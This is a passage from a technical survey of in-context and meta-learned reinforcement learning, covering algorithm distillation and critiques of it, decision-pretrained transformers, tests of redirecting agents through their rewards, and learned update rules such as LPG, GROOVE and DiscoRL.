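The sums run over tasks n and time steps t. Within each task's history, aₜ is the recorded action, oₜ is the current observation, and hₜ₋₁ is the preceding stretch of observations, actions and rewards. On a new task the transformer starts with an empty context and chooses its own actions. Each result enters the context, and the oldest entries drop out when the context is full.

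A transformer can learn to improve by imitating agents that were themselves improving when they were recorded. Suppose a source agent picks the best action 30% of the time in one episode, 35% in the next and 40% in the one after. A transformer that copied the latest episode in its context would give the best action a probability of 35% in the third. A probability of 40% gives a lower loss, so training pushes the transformer towards a policy slightly better than the one in its context. When the transformer acts on its own predictions, the better episode enters its context, and the next prediction can be better again.

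Algorithm distillation works only if the context is long enough to show the source agent improving, since the agent hardly changes within a single episode. Laskin and colleagues saw the first signs of learning with a context about one episode long, but nearly optimal results required a context of two to four episodes.

A model trained only on expert histories does not learn to improve. An expert behaves the same way in every episode, so the model can reach the lowest loss by copying the previous episode. The expert also never searches, which an agent on a new task has to do. Laskin and colleagues tested this with a baseline called expert distillation, which used the same transformer and the same long contexts but trained only on expert episodes.

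### From bandits to a water maze

Their bandit had ten arms and 100 pulls. In training, the rewards lay under the odd-numbered arms 95% of the time, and in the test under the even-numbered arms 95% of the time. The source algorithm was UCB, which pulls the arm with the highest value of

average reward so far + c · √( 2 ln t / number of pulls of this arm )

With c = 1 after 100 pulls, an arm with 50 pulls and an average reward of 0.6 scores 1.03, while an arm with two pulls and an average reward of 0.4 scores 2.55, so UCB pulls the less-tried arm next.

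The distilled transformer and RL² both learned new bandits like those in training. On the reversed bandits, the transformer did nearly as well as UCB and better than RL². Expert distillation did poorly on both kinds of bandit. The transformer probably did better than RL² because UCB ignores the arms' numbers, so its histories show a learner trying every arm. RL² is trained to maximise reward on the training bandits, which encourages a preference for odd-numbered arms. Part of the transformer's generality came from a hand-designed teacher, as it did for the learned optimizers that began by imitating Adam or Muon. The shift is also milder than it sounds, because even-numbered arms sometimes gave rewards in training.

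In the other environments, the agent can find a hidden goal only through its rewards. In the dark rooms it sees only its own coordinates, and in Watermaze it sees small colour images of a three-dimensional pool.

| Environment | Possible tasks | Steps per episode | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 81 goal cells | 20 | 1 for each step on the goal |
| Dark Room (Hard) | 289 goal cells | 20 | 1, once, for reaching the goal |
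| Dark Key-to-Door | 81 × 81 = 6,561 pairs of cells | 50 | 1 for the key, then 1 for the door |
| Watermaze | Any point in the pool | 50 | 1 for reaching the platform |

Laskin and colleagues collected 2,000 learning histories for the dark environments and 4,000 for Watermaze. The distilled transformer improved with experience in all four environments. Expert distillation failed to learn in most of them and improved slightly in Key-to-Door, where the agent starts each episode at a random place, sometimes beside the key. The transformer matched the final performance of RL² in the dark environments and came within 13% of it on Watermaze, although RL² had trained for a billion steps of interaction. The source algorithms ended slightly higher than both, but each of their runs produced a network for only one task.

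The transformer needed far fewer steps on a new task than its source algorithm did, partly because the source ran up to 100 copies of the agent in parallel. Each copy's saved history therefore shows all the progress but as little as a hundredth of the experience. Laskin and colleagues got a similar effect from a source with a single agent by keeping only every tenth episode, which cut 2,000 episodes per task to 200. Between neighbouring episodes in the shortened history, the agent makes ten episodes' worth of progress, and the transformer learns to do the same. The comparison is also uneven because the source started every task from scratch, while the transformer had already trained on many similar tasks.

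The number of training tasks mattered here, as it did in regression. In Key-to-Door, transformers trained on 18 tasks or fewer showed no learning on new tasks, and those trained on 37 to 151 showed a little. The best performers were trained on 1,212 and 2,424 tasks, or 18% and 37% of all possible tasks.

### Policy improvement or recall?

Laskin and colleagues conclude that the transformer learned a policy-improvement operator, a procedure that takes the behaviour in the context and outputs better behaviour. Sam Marks disputes this in a LessWrong post, *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper*. He argues that the tasks are nearly identical and so simple that a much cruder rule would be enough. Under this rule, the agent returns to where an episode in the context found the reward, and if none did, it moves more or less at random.

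This rule is close to optimal in Dark Room. The agent starts in the centre, at most eight steps from the goal, so once it has found the goal it can reach it by the eighth of its 20 steps in every later episode. Duan and colleagues describe the same strategy as optimal in their mazes, where the agent should explore in the first episode and then go straight to the target. Their network partly learned this, and its successful runs shortened from 52.4 steps in the first episode to 39.1 in the second. A perfect learning algorithm would therefore behave in Dark Room much as Marks's rule does, so a high score there isn't enough to distinguish the two.

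Several of the other results are equally ambiguous. Laskin and colleagues filled the context with partial histories of source agents, ranging from nearly random to nearly expert, and the transformer improved on all of them, faster when the starting policy was better. Recall would also explain this, because a better agent's episodes are more likely to contain the goal. Key-to-Door only adds a second place to recall. Marks points out that every episode in the expert distillation data succeeded, so the rewards gave the network no information, and he guesses that the network picks a goal from training and keeps returning there.

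A commenter under the post asked why a model trained to copy slow learners learns faster than they do, and suggested that repeating a successful run may be an easy rule to learn. The parallel and shortened histories explain some of this speed without any such rule.

The bandit result is the best evidence for Laskin and colleagues' claim. If the arms give random rewards, as in Duan and colleagues' bandits, a single reward is weak evidence of which arm is best, and an agent has to compare average rewards to keep up with UCB. But the transformer in that experiment was trained on UCB histories, so the result shows that distillation can teach a transformer to compare averages, not that the Dark Room transformer learned to do so.

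Marks's rule still meets Run and Ding's definition of in-context reinforcement learning, but it would count as task identification, since the agent only has to work out which of 81 goals it faces. Marks says he would change his mind if an agent trained on Dark Room learned a clearly different task in context, such as collecting keys and unlocking boxes. Laskin and colleagues report no such test.

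### Two tests that would separate the readings

An easier experiment uses Dark Room itself, where an experimenter can write the transformer's context by hand. The experimenter puts the goal four steps from the centre and fills the context with episodes in which the agent reaches it by a wandering 12-step route and then stays, earning 9 rewards per episode. An agent that remembers the goal's location would walk straight there in its next episode and earn 17. An agent that has learned to improve policies the way its source algorithm did would mostly keep the old route and shorten it over several episodes. The experimenter can compare the agent's gain in its next episode with the largest gain between consecutive episodes in the source histories.

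A direct walk would not show whether the transformer had learned something better than its source, so a further test should use random rewards to make a single success uninformative. The room could have two goal cells, A and B, each three steps from the centre. Each step on A would give a reward of 1 with probability 0.2, and each step on B would do so with probability 0.8. In an early episode in the context, the agent spends three steps on B and collects two rewards. In the latest episode, it spends 18 steps on A and collects four.

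| Test | Recall of where reward was found | Policy improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reached by a long route | 17 rewards in the next episode | Slightly more than 9, rising gradually |
| Two cells that pay at random | Returns to A, about 3.6 rewards per episode | Moves to B, about 14.4 rewards per episode |

Cell A has both the most recent reward and the most rewards, so an agent that follows either will return there. It will also stay, since the chance of an episode on A with no reward is only 0.8¹⁸, or about 2%. B gave two rewards in three visits and A gave four in 18, so only an agent that compares rewards per visit has a reason to prefer B.

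If the transformer chose B, recall would be a poor explanation of what it had learned. If it stayed on A, the result would be harder to interpret. The transformer had never seen goals that give a reward at random, so it might have learned to improve policies only where goals always give one. The source algorithm should therefore run in the same room as a control, because it too could settle on A.

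### Predicting the best action

Jonathan Lee and colleagues proposed a different kind of imitation in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Their decision-pretrained transformer doesn't copy a learner. For each training task, the experimenter collects some interactions, which can come from an agent that acts at random, and labels them with the task's best action a*. The transformer learns to predict that label from the interactions. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, write the loss for a bandit as

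L(θ) = the average, over tasks, of − Σₜ log P_θ( a* | first t interactions )

This method therefore requires a solution to every training task, while algorithm distillation requires records of an agent learning each one. The 2023 theory paper *Transformers as Decision Makers* supports the claim that the decision-pretrained transformer can learn from random data. It treats the method as one case of imitating an expert algorithm, and finds that in this case the expert algorithm does not depend on how the experimenter collected the interactions.

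The transformer explores without having been shown any example of exploration. Suppose there are two equally likely bandits. In one, arm 1 gives a reward with probability 0.8 and arm 2 with probability 0.2, and in the other these are reversed. If the first pull of arm 1 gives a reward, then by Bayes' rule arm 1 is the better arm with probability 0.8, so the transformer with the lowest loss assigns it a probability of 0.8. An agent that draws its next action from these probabilities tries arm 2 one time in five. After a second reward from arm 1, it would try arm 2 only about 6% of the time.

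Drawing actions in this way is called Thompson sampling, or posterior sampling. Lee and colleagues prove, under idealised assumptions, that their transformer does this and can learn faster than the algorithms that collected its data. They also report success on tasks outside the training distribution. An exact posterior sampler gives such tasks no weight, so the transformer must succeed either because it departs from the exact posterior or because the new tasks' best actions resemble those of the training tasks.

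### Performing like an algorithm without running it

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues tested whether trained networks are posterior samplers by checking two properties that every such sampler must have. First, its choices can depend only on how often each arm was pulled and how much reward it gave, so reordering the same results must not change them. Second, its current probabilities must equal the average of its future ones. In the two-bandit example, the probability of choosing arm 1 is 0.8 after one reward. A second pull of arm 1 either succeeds, with probability 0.68, and raises this to 0.94, or fails, with probability 0.32, and lowers it to 0.5, so the average is still 0.8.

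Decision-pretrained transformers trained on three kinds of bandit were tested on 5,000 sampled contexts, before and after changes that should not have affected their choices. Their choices differed systematically in every test. Testing the property about future probabilities requires a network that also predicts rewards, so two variants that do were built. One failed in all the settings, and the other in all but two. An architecture that ignores the order of its inputs passes the sorting test by construction, but it still failed the remaining tests.

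A test with 5,000 samples can detect very small deviations, so these results show that the networks are not exact posterior samplers, but are weaker evidence of how far off they are. One variant was trained on the histories of Thompson sampling, much as in algorithm distillation. It performed about as well as its teacher on bandits with normally distributed rewards, but still failed both tests. Matching a teacher's score is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the teacher's algorithm, and the same is true for the transformer that nearly matched UCB.

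Research since 2025 has not settled what distilled agents learn. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) reports that most work on in-context reinforcement learning has used small models trained from scratch on games or robotics. It adds that language models in bandit experiments often needed artificial help and still performed worse than hand-designed algorithms. In *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) say the mechanisms of adaptation are poorly understood. They observed that the returns of algorithm distillation sometimes drop sharply during a test, which a reliable policy-improvement procedure would avoid.

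They attribute these drops to noise in the rewards of a few episodes, and also train the transformer to predict its expected return and write that prediction into its context. On a grid world with many walls to cross, this raised the average return on unseen tasks from 0.865 to 0.902, a smaller difference than the variation between tasks. A short context could also produce such drops, since a few bad episodes would push the last successful one out of it. A reply under Marks's post argues more broadly that a single good episode reveals everything about a Dark Room task, but an agent in a large environment with random events would need statistics from far more experience than its context could hold.

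## Redirecting an agent through its rewards, within and across environment families

A route planner can take a new destination without any change to its program. An agent that learns in context has no separate input for a goal, but it does receive rewards, so an experimenter can reward it for something new and see whether its behaviour changes to earn that reward. If it does so over a wide range of reward functions, the reward works like the goal input of a general-purpose search process. If the agent uses rewards only to identify which familiar task it faces, it will do well only when the new reward function resembles one from meta-training.

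### What redirection requires

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, writes an environment as

M = (S, A, P, r, ρ, H)

Here S is the set of states, A the set of actions, P the probabilities of the next state, r the reward function, ρ the distribution of starting states and H the length of an episode. P and r stay the same from one episode to the next.

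Redirecting an agent through its rewards means replacing its reward function r with another, r′, while keeping its weights fixed, and therefore also its mapping from histories to actions. The redirection succeeds if, after some episodes under r′, the agent earns nearly as much reward as a good algorithm designed for r′ would. The test is informative only if behaviour that was good under r is poor under r′, and if the agent cannot detect the change from its observations alone.

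*Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) gives a very small example. An agent chooses between actions 0 and 1 and gets a reward of 1 if its action differs from a hidden bit c. An agent that ignores its rewards is right half the time. An agent that reads its history needs only one try to find the right action, because a reward of 0 means it should switch. Over ten tries, it gets an average total reward of 9.5 instead of 5. It can be redirected perfectly between two reward functions, but the reward only identifies which of two known tasks is present.

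How much a success shows depends on how far the test differs from meta-training. The easiest test sets a new goal of a kind that meta-training included, such as a different goal cell in a dark room. A harder test keeps the environment but introduces a kind of reward that meta-training lacked, such as a penalty. The hardest test changes the observations, the actions and the dynamics (how the environment responds to actions) along with the reward.

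### Two agents on a 9×9 grid

Two hypothetical agents show why the mildest test is not enough. Each starts every 20-step episode in the centre of a 9×9 grid and sees only its own coordinates. In meta-training, one of the other 80 cells gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends on it.

Both agents spend their first four episodes visiting every cell. Twenty steps are exactly enough to walk from the centre through a block of four by five cells, and four such blocks, arranged like the sails of a windmill, cover the 80 cells. From the fifth episode on, the settler goes to the first cell that gave a nonzero reward and stays there. The comparer uses its recorded rewards to calculate what it would earn by walking to each cell and staying there, then picks the best cell.

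If the goal is d steps from the centre, both agents earn 21 − d per episode. They take the same actions on all 80 tasks, so no outer loss computed on those tasks can distinguish them. Other reward functions can:

| Reward function | Settler, per episode | Comparer, per episode |
|---|---|---|
| One cell, four steps away, pays 1 | 17 | 17 |
| A cell four steps away pays 0.2, and one six steps away pays 1 | 3.4 | 15 |
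| One cell, four steps away, pays −1 | −17 | 0 |
| Every cell pays its distance from the centre divided by 8 | 2.5 | 16.5 |
| Every cell at least five steps from the centre pays 1 | 16 | 16 |

The second row assumes that the agents come across the poorer cell first. If they find the better one first, both settle there and earn 15. An experimenter should therefore run the test twice, swapping the two cells' rewards between runs. The comparer will go to whichever cell has the reward of 1, while the settler will return to the same cell both times.

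The settler's loss on the penalty depends on whether it learned to stay on cells with any reward other than 0 or only on cells with a reward greater than 0. Meta-training doesn't determine which, because every training reward was 0 or 1 and both rules pick out the same cells. A settler with the second rule would not stay on the penalty. It would find no goal, and its training doesn't indicate what it would do next, since every training grid contained a goal.

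In the last two rows, the agent earns its reward by staying away from the centre. The graded version separates the agents because the settler stops at the first cell it enters, where the reward is only 0.125 per step. The all-or-nothing version does not separate them, because every rewarded cell gives the same reward. Success with an unfamiliar reward function is therefore not enough to show that an agent compares returns.

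An outer loop that maximises total reward would favour a third agent, which stops exploring as soon as it finds the goal. In the episode when it finds the goal, this agent earns 10.5 on average, while the other two earn 1. On the grid with two rewarding cells, it might never find the better one. Training on single goals therefore doesn't encourage an agent to compare cells, and somewhat discourages it.

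The comparer has limits too. In Key-to-Door, the key gives a reward once and opens a door that also gives a reward once. The comparer would walk to the key and wait there for more reward.

### New goals, and new actions for reaching them

Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces*, tested new goals together with new actions. Each action in their dark room was a sequence of three moves, chosen from up, down, left, right and stay, which gives 5³ = 125 actions. Training used 50 of these actions and none of the test goals. A transformer trained by algorithm distillation found new goals well with the 50 familiar actions, but did worse when the experimenters reordered or replaced those actions. Adding reordered actions to the training data did not help, although in GPICL shuffling the labels was enough to teach a transformer to ignore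 their order.

Their alternative, Headless-AD, removes the transformer's last layer, which has one output for each action. Every training step assigns each action a new random vector, and a list of these vectors opens the context. The network outputs a vector of its own, and the probability of action i is

P(i) = exp(similarity to action i's vector) / (the sum of this quantity over all actions)

The vectors have no inherent meaning, so the network has to learn from its history what each action does. Headless-AD's success rate averaged 0.87 across all the action sets, including the full set of 125 actions. On bandits, Sinii and colleagues scored it on a scale where 0 is random choice and 1 is Thompson sampling. Trained on 4 to 20 arms, it scored 0.97 with 20 arms and 1.02 with 50, but only 0.55 with 50 arms without the opening list.

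The dark-room result shows flexibility about actions more than about rewards. Every dark-room task gives a reward of 1 at a single location, so an agent could solve it by searching until it finds the reward and then staying there. The bandit result is stronger evidence of flexibility about rewards, since the arms give rewards at random.

Kirsch's doctoral thesis, *Automating AI Research* (2025), reports a test in which the agent had to do the opposite of what it had learned. The Ant, the four-legged robot from the VeLO tests, earns reward for running in one of two opposite directions, but its observations do not indicate which one. A transformer meta-trained on both directions adapted to either, but a transformer meta-trained on a single direction did not learn the other, even though the rewards in its context showed that it was running the wrong way.

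The failure is unsurprising, because a network trained on one direction never needed its rewards to decide what to do. In some runs, the other transformer misidentified the direction and kept going the wrong way. Kirsch suggests that the agent settles on a task early and then acts on the states it has visited, not on the rewards. If so, the agent used the rewards to identify the task only briefly, if at all, and could not easily correct a mistake.

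### New tasks for a familiar robot

In *Vintix*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025) trained one transformer with 300 million parameters on 87 simulated control tasks from four domains. The largest group was 45 tasks for one robot arm from the Meta-World benchmark, all with the same observation and action format. The model's context holds up to 8,192 steps of experience. On the training tasks, it started poorly and improved over many episodes until it nearly matched the trained policies that had produced its data.

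Those data were not records of learning. To save compute, Polubarov and colleagues imitated a learning history by mixing a demonstrator's actions with random noise:

action = (1 − ε) · (demonstrator's action) + ε · (random action)

The noise level ε fell from 1 to 0, so the recorded behaviour went from random to expert. Vintix was trained to predict these actions with the smallest squared error. If the random actions average 0, the best prediction is (1 − ε) times the demonstrator's action, and computing it requires identifying the demonstrator and the current noise level. Rewards can help the network estimate both, but the improvement in the data followed a preset schedule and was not caused by the rewards. Training therefore encourages the network to use rewards as cues, but gives it little practice in working out which actions a new reward function favours.

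The results on new tasks fit this reading. After training on 15 tasks for pairs of robot hands and 45 for the arm, Vintix reached 47% of the expert score on unlocking a door with the arm and 31% of the demonstrator's score on opening a door inwards with the hands. It did no better than random actions on picking objects from a bin, and worse than random on a task with a kettle. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that it cannot yet handle significantly new tasks, and attribute this to the small number of training tasks. More tasks might well help, but they would not change what the model learns from the noise-based data. The new tasks also involve new objects, so the failures are not due to the reward alone. A cleaner test would keep a scene from meta-training and reward the opposite outcome. *Vintix II* (2026) builds on the decision-pretrained transformer instead of algorithm distillation.

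Vintix did much better when only physical parameters changed. With gravity 10% higher or lower, or with added viscosity, it still came close to the demonstrators' performance, though it took more episodes. It also worked when an industrial control setting ranged from 80 to 100, after training on values from 0 to 75.

### New bodies and generated worlds

Vintix cannot act in an environment with an unfamiliar format, because it has separate trained input and output layers for each group of tasks. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, removed this obstacle with random projections. They recorded PPO as it trained the Ant to run, then multiplied the observations by one random matrix to give 64 numbers and the actions by another to give 16. Each new pair of matrices makes a new task from the same recordings. A transformer read a stretch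 of experience from one PPO policy and learned to predict the actions of a later, better one. The larger the gap between the two policies, the faster the transformer learned at test time. At the extreme, with the best policy as the target on a single task, the transformer just memorized that policy.

They then tested the agent, with its weights frozen, on a two-jointed arm reaching for a target (Reacher), a two-legged runner (HalfCheetah) and a pole balanced on a cart. Its returns rose with experience on all three. According to Kirsch, it tended to learn in fewer steps than PPO but levelled off at much lower performance.

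The agent's rising returns on HalfCheetah are weak evidence that it had found the new goal. HalfCheetah rewards forward speed and penalizes effort, so a robot that does nothing gets a return of about 0. The agent's return started near −200 and was still well below 0 after about 60 episodes. Smaller movements would produce this kind of improvement without any running. The experiment also changed the body, the dynamics and the reward at once, so it cannot show how much the agent relied on its rewards.

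One recording of one robot provides only a narrow range of tasks. *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) generates whole environments at random with a system called AnyMDP. Each environment is a table that lists, for a finite set of states and actions, where each action leads and what reward it gives. For a 9×9 grid with five actions, the reward table would have 81 × 5 = 405 entries. The generator is meant to supply many tasks with little built-in structure.

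If rewards vary across the table, an agent that settles without comparing returns does badly, so this kind of meta-training gives agents a reason to compare them. But if the entries are independent, one state's rewards don't predict another's, and the agent has to try all 405 combinations to learn what each one yields. It gets no practice in treating similar states alike, which a robot with continuous sensors has to do. Wang and colleagues also call Laskin and colleagues' distillation method ineffective for training at scale, and developed their own variant. Polubarov and colleagues judge distillation more favourably, but mainly on the tasks they trained on.

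### When does a benchmark require inference from context?

Vintix's success under changed gravity is evidence of learning in context only if the task demanded it. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, propose a way to check. Many benchmarks vary a hidden physical parameter θ between episodes to test whether a model infers it. Smirnov and colleagues measure how much better one could predict the next state s′ if told θ, given the current state s and action a:

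headroom = I(θ; s′ | s, a)

This is the mutual information, the average gain in the log probability assigned to what happens. They ran 5,000 episodes of random actions in each of three environments. In one, a hidden wind pushes the agent around a grid. In another, actions fail with a hidden probability. In the third, a hidden corner attracts a moving point.

| Environment | Difference between dynamics at fixed reference points | Headroom at the states visited |
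|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.871 | 0.077 |
| Failing actions | 0.062 | 0.055 |
| Attracting corner | 1.006 | 0.109 |

Knowing the wind would multiply the probability given to the correct next state by a geometric average of about 2.4 at the reference points, but by only 1.08 at the states the agent visited. The wind had already blown the agent towards one side, so its position revealed the wind. Walls also hid the effect of the wind at some visited states. Moving the agent to a random position and direction every two steps raised the headroom for wind from 0.078 to 0.723. When actions fail at random, the headroom is low because the dynamics hardly differ.

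A model with no memory could therefore do nearly as well as one that infers the wind. The same may be true of Vintix's changes of gravity and viscosity, whose headroom nobody has reported. Low headroom would make Vintix's results weak evidence of inference, though not wrong. The headroom measure covers only one-step prediction under random actions, and a trained policy visits other states.

Smirnov and colleagues kept rewards the same throughout, but the same question applies to rewards: how much more could an agent earn if told the reward function? On the 9×9 grid with a single goal, an agent told the goal earns 16.5 per episode on average. An agent that ignores its rewards averages 0.25 whatever route it takes, provided it leaves the centre and doesn't return. An agent therefore has to use its rewards to do well on the grid, but in a manipulation task the objects in view may reveal what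 to do. Replacing the rewards in the agent's context with zeros would show whether it uses them.

A task may require an agent to read its rewards, but only as a cue. On the single-goal grid, the agent only has to use the rewards to identify one cell of 80. A test can show that an agent treats reward as something to increase only if reading the rewards produces a large gain and a settler fails on the reward function.

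### Goal input or cue

The experiments with reversed rewards suggest that current agents can be redirected when their training data or architecture has already made the reversed task familiar. Distilled transformers found the good arms on the reversed odd-and-even bandits, but their training had included a few bandits of that kind. SymLA adapted when the rewards of the heart and the trap were swapped, but its architecture treats that swap as a mere reordering of its inputs. The Ant that had learned to run in one direction had no such help and did not turn round.

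A goal input and a cue thus differ in range. The settler can be redirected among 80 single-goal reward functions, and the comparer among all fixed assignments of rewards to cells, including penalties and unequal positive rewards. For distilled agents, the evidence supports reward as a goal input on bandits, where they compare rewards and cope with more than twice as many arms as in training. In dark rooms and robot tasks, their results are mostly consistent with reward as a cue. The Ant's failure to turn round and Vintix's failures on new tasks count against a wider range, and the gains on Reacher, HalfCheetah and the cart are too ambiguous to establish one.

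## Learned update rules for reinforcement learning

The agents in the last two sections had frozen weights. A third design keeps updating the agent's weights by gradient descent and meta-trains only the rule that turns experience into training targets.

| Design | What meta-training supplies | What stays hand-written on a new task |
|---|---|---|
| Learned optimizer, such as VeLO | The step from gradient to weight change | The loss and its gradient |
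| Learned update rule | The targets that define the loss | The gradient and the optimizer |
| In-context agent | The whole learning procedure | Nothing |

VeLO did badly in reinforcement learning with gradients from a hand-written loss. A learned update rule replaces that loss.

### What the rule receives and what it outputs

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) introduced a rule called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG). The agent is an ordinary network with weights θ. For each state s, it outputs a probability for every action and a vector y of 30 numbers that add up to 1. Hand-designed algorithms often have the agent predict its future reward from each state (a value function) and correct each prediction using the next one (bootstrapping). In LPG, y has no predefined meaning, and meta-training determines its use.

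At each time step LPG receives the reward, a flag for the end of the episode, the discount factor γ (how much less a reward counts for each step of delay), the probability that the agent gave to its chosen action, and y for the current and next states. LPG is an LSTM that reads 20 steps of experience backwards, so its output for each step depends on what happened afterwards. That output is a number π̂ and a target vector ŷ, and the agent's weights change by

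change of θ ∝ π̂ · ∇log π(a|s) − α · ∇KL(y ‖ ŷ)

The first term makes the chosen action a more likely in state s if π̂ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The second term moves y towards ŷ by reducing the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and α sets the strength of this term. Backpropagation computes both gradients.

LPG never receives the observation or the identity of the action, so, like SymLA, it learns the same way when observations or actions are reordered. It can still adapt to other features of its training tasks, such as the size and delay of rewards.

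The outer loop ran 960 agents in parallel, each in its own environment. After every five updates to an agent, the loop differentiated through those updates to find how to change LPG's weights to raise the agent's return. Meta-training took about ten billion environment steps.

### From fifteen toy environments to Atari

Ten of the training environments were grid worlds with objects to collect or avoid. The other five were chains in which the agent's first action determined a reward that arrived up to 50 steps later. LPG beat A2C (advantage actor-critic), a standard hand-designed algorithm, on most of the 15 environments. A variant that used a hand-designed value function in place of y did much worse than LPG. Oh and colleagues found that a small network could recover the expected future reward from y almost as accurately as from a hand-designed value function. It could also recover expected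 rewards over shorter horizons from y, which the hand-designed function did not contain.

Oh and colleagues then froze LPG and used it to train new agents on 57 Atari games. These agents used large convolutional networks to process images, whereas most of the toy agents were tables with an entry for each state. The Atari agents exceeded human scores on 14 games. A2C did better overall, although LPG beat it on a few games. The test was not entirely blind, because they chose the rule and its settings by their results on two of the games, Breakout and Boxing, and added a correction term that slightly improved the Atari scores.

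The Atari games are a new family of tasks with shared structure, and few of the learned systems described so far have been applied to tasks further from their training. Performance rose with the number of toy environments used in training, and the delayed chains helped especially. Oh and colleagues concluded that a larger set of environments might be enough to discover a general-purpose algorithm.

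### Choosing levels by regret

Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, pointed out that this evidence came from only three sets of environments, which differed in the number and kind of environments they contained. To separate these two factors, they meta-trained LPG on random samples of grid-world levels and tested it on Min-Atar, a simplified version of four Atari games. Training on more levels gave better results, but five levels that people had designed to be instructive did better than 64 random ones.

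Their method, GROOVE, finds instructive levels automatically. It keeps LPG's architecture and scores each level by

regret = final return of an agent trained by A2C − final return of an agent trained by the learned rule

If the A2C agent ends with a return of 8 on a level and the agent trained with the learned rule ends with 3, the regret is 5. The level then goes into a store from which the outer loop draws half of its tasks. On an unsolvable level, both agents get 0, so the regret is 0. Choosing the levels where the learned rule does worst would fill the store with unsolvable levels.

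After meta-training only on grid worlds, GROOVE had a higher average score than LPG on 39 Atari games and a lower one on 17, with one tie. On four games from the ProcGen benchmark, it scored higher on two, lower on one and the same on one. Its Atari scores remained below those of the best hand-designed algorithms.

Measuring regret against A2C worked better than measuring it against the best possible policy, which can be computed on a grid. Jackson and colleagues suggest that regret against the best policy ignores training time and so selects artificially hard levels. A2C also worked better than PPO as the baseline, which they explain by saying that LPG's form of update can represent A2C but not PPO. Human knowledge thus entered GROOVE through the choice of tasks, because a hand-designed algorithm was used to identify the levels from which a rule of this kind can learn.

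### Fifty-seven games or 103

A later team, also led by Junhyuk Oh, replaced the toy environments with full benchmarks. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the project page for their *Nature* paper "Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms", describes their rule, DiscoRL. Its agents make several predictions, some with a fixed meaning and some without. A trained meta-network sets targets for these predictions and for the policy. Some of the predictions without a fixed meaning came to anticipate large rewards and how random the agent's future choices would be.

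The team discovered one rule, Disco57, on the 57 Atari games alone. For Disco103, they added 46 environments from ProcGen, whose levels a program generates, and DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. They tested both rules on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack, and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, none of which they had used to discover the rules.

Oh and colleagues report that the rules did well on unseen environments with very different observations and actions, and that performance rose with the number, diversity and complexity of the training environments and with the total experience. The page gives no scores, so it doesn't show how large the effect was. Going from 57 to 103 environments also changed both their number and their kind, so the two effects can't be separated, the same difficulty that Jackson and colleagues found in the earlier work. Still, this is the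 most direct comparison between narrow and broad meta-training of one design, and broad meta-training did better.

Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban are the important tests of transfer. Later papers credit Disco103 with leading results on Atari and ProcGen, but it was trained on both benchmarks. On ProcGen and DMLab-30, only Disco57's results show transfer.

The rules also worked for agents with many more parameters and much more data than the agents used to discover them. VeLO had failed when scaled up to larger models and longer runs.

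### Tests by other researchers

Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested the released update rule Disco103 on small games. In Catch, where the agent moves a paddle under a falling ball, Luo multiplied all the rewards by a constant. Disco103 kept at least 80% of the best possible score for constants from 0.001 to 1,000. Part of this range comes from a memory that the rule carries between updates. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, the rule worked only for constants from 1 to 1,000. Copying in the memory from a run with rewards a million times larger cut the score on the smallest rewards from 0.90 to 0.53. So the rule adapts to the size of the rewards while its own weights stay frozen, much like an in-context learner. The agent's weights still change by gradient descent.

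Disco103 had mixed results against hand-designed algorithms. In a version of Catch that never resets, it scored 0.94 and DQN, a standard value-learning algorithm, scored 0.77. On a tracking task, DQN scored 0.96 and Disco103 scored 0.73. When Luo reversed the meaning of the actions midway through Catch, Disco103 recovered much better than DQN, but the advantage disappeared when both stored the same amount of past experience. On DeepSea, which hides one reward behind a long sequence of correct moves, Disco103 handled the same depth as A2C and DQN.

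Gaspard (2026) repeated the discovery procedure on a much smaller scale to test whether random neural networks could serve as the training games. In *GREMLIN*, networks with random weights generate each game's dynamics and rewards, and a screening step keeps only games on which a version of DQN beats simple action patterns. Gaspard meta-trained one rule on 16 such games for 225 million steps, compared with the roughly 34 billion he estimates for Disco57. The table gives average returns after four million steps on six human-made tasks, where higher is better.

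| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.42 | 3.48 | 1.55 | 9.18 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN's rule did better than its untrained starting point on all six tasks but worse than DQN on all six, so even training on random games produced some improvement that carried over to other tasks. Disco103 beat DQN only on Qbert and Seaquest, two Atari games from its own training set, and lost on both tasks from outside that set. This is weak evidence against Disco103, because the agents read the console's memory instead of the screen, had small networks, and trained for a fraction of the steps used by the agents in Disco103's discovery. There were also only five agents per task, and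 the scores varied a great deal.

Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested Disco103, which had been trained only with single agents, in cooperative games where other agents learn at the same time. In a short navigation task, the team's return rose by 1.07, but the Disco103 agent did 0.12 worse than before training when paired with its partner's original policy, so the partner had compensated for its decline. After eight times as much training, Disco103 was slightly ahead of MAPPO, the multi-agent version of PPO. In the cooking game Overcooked, agents trained with MAPPO scored 18.5 with their usual partners and 3.0 with unfamiliar ones, while Disco103's agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners.

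### A formula instead of a network

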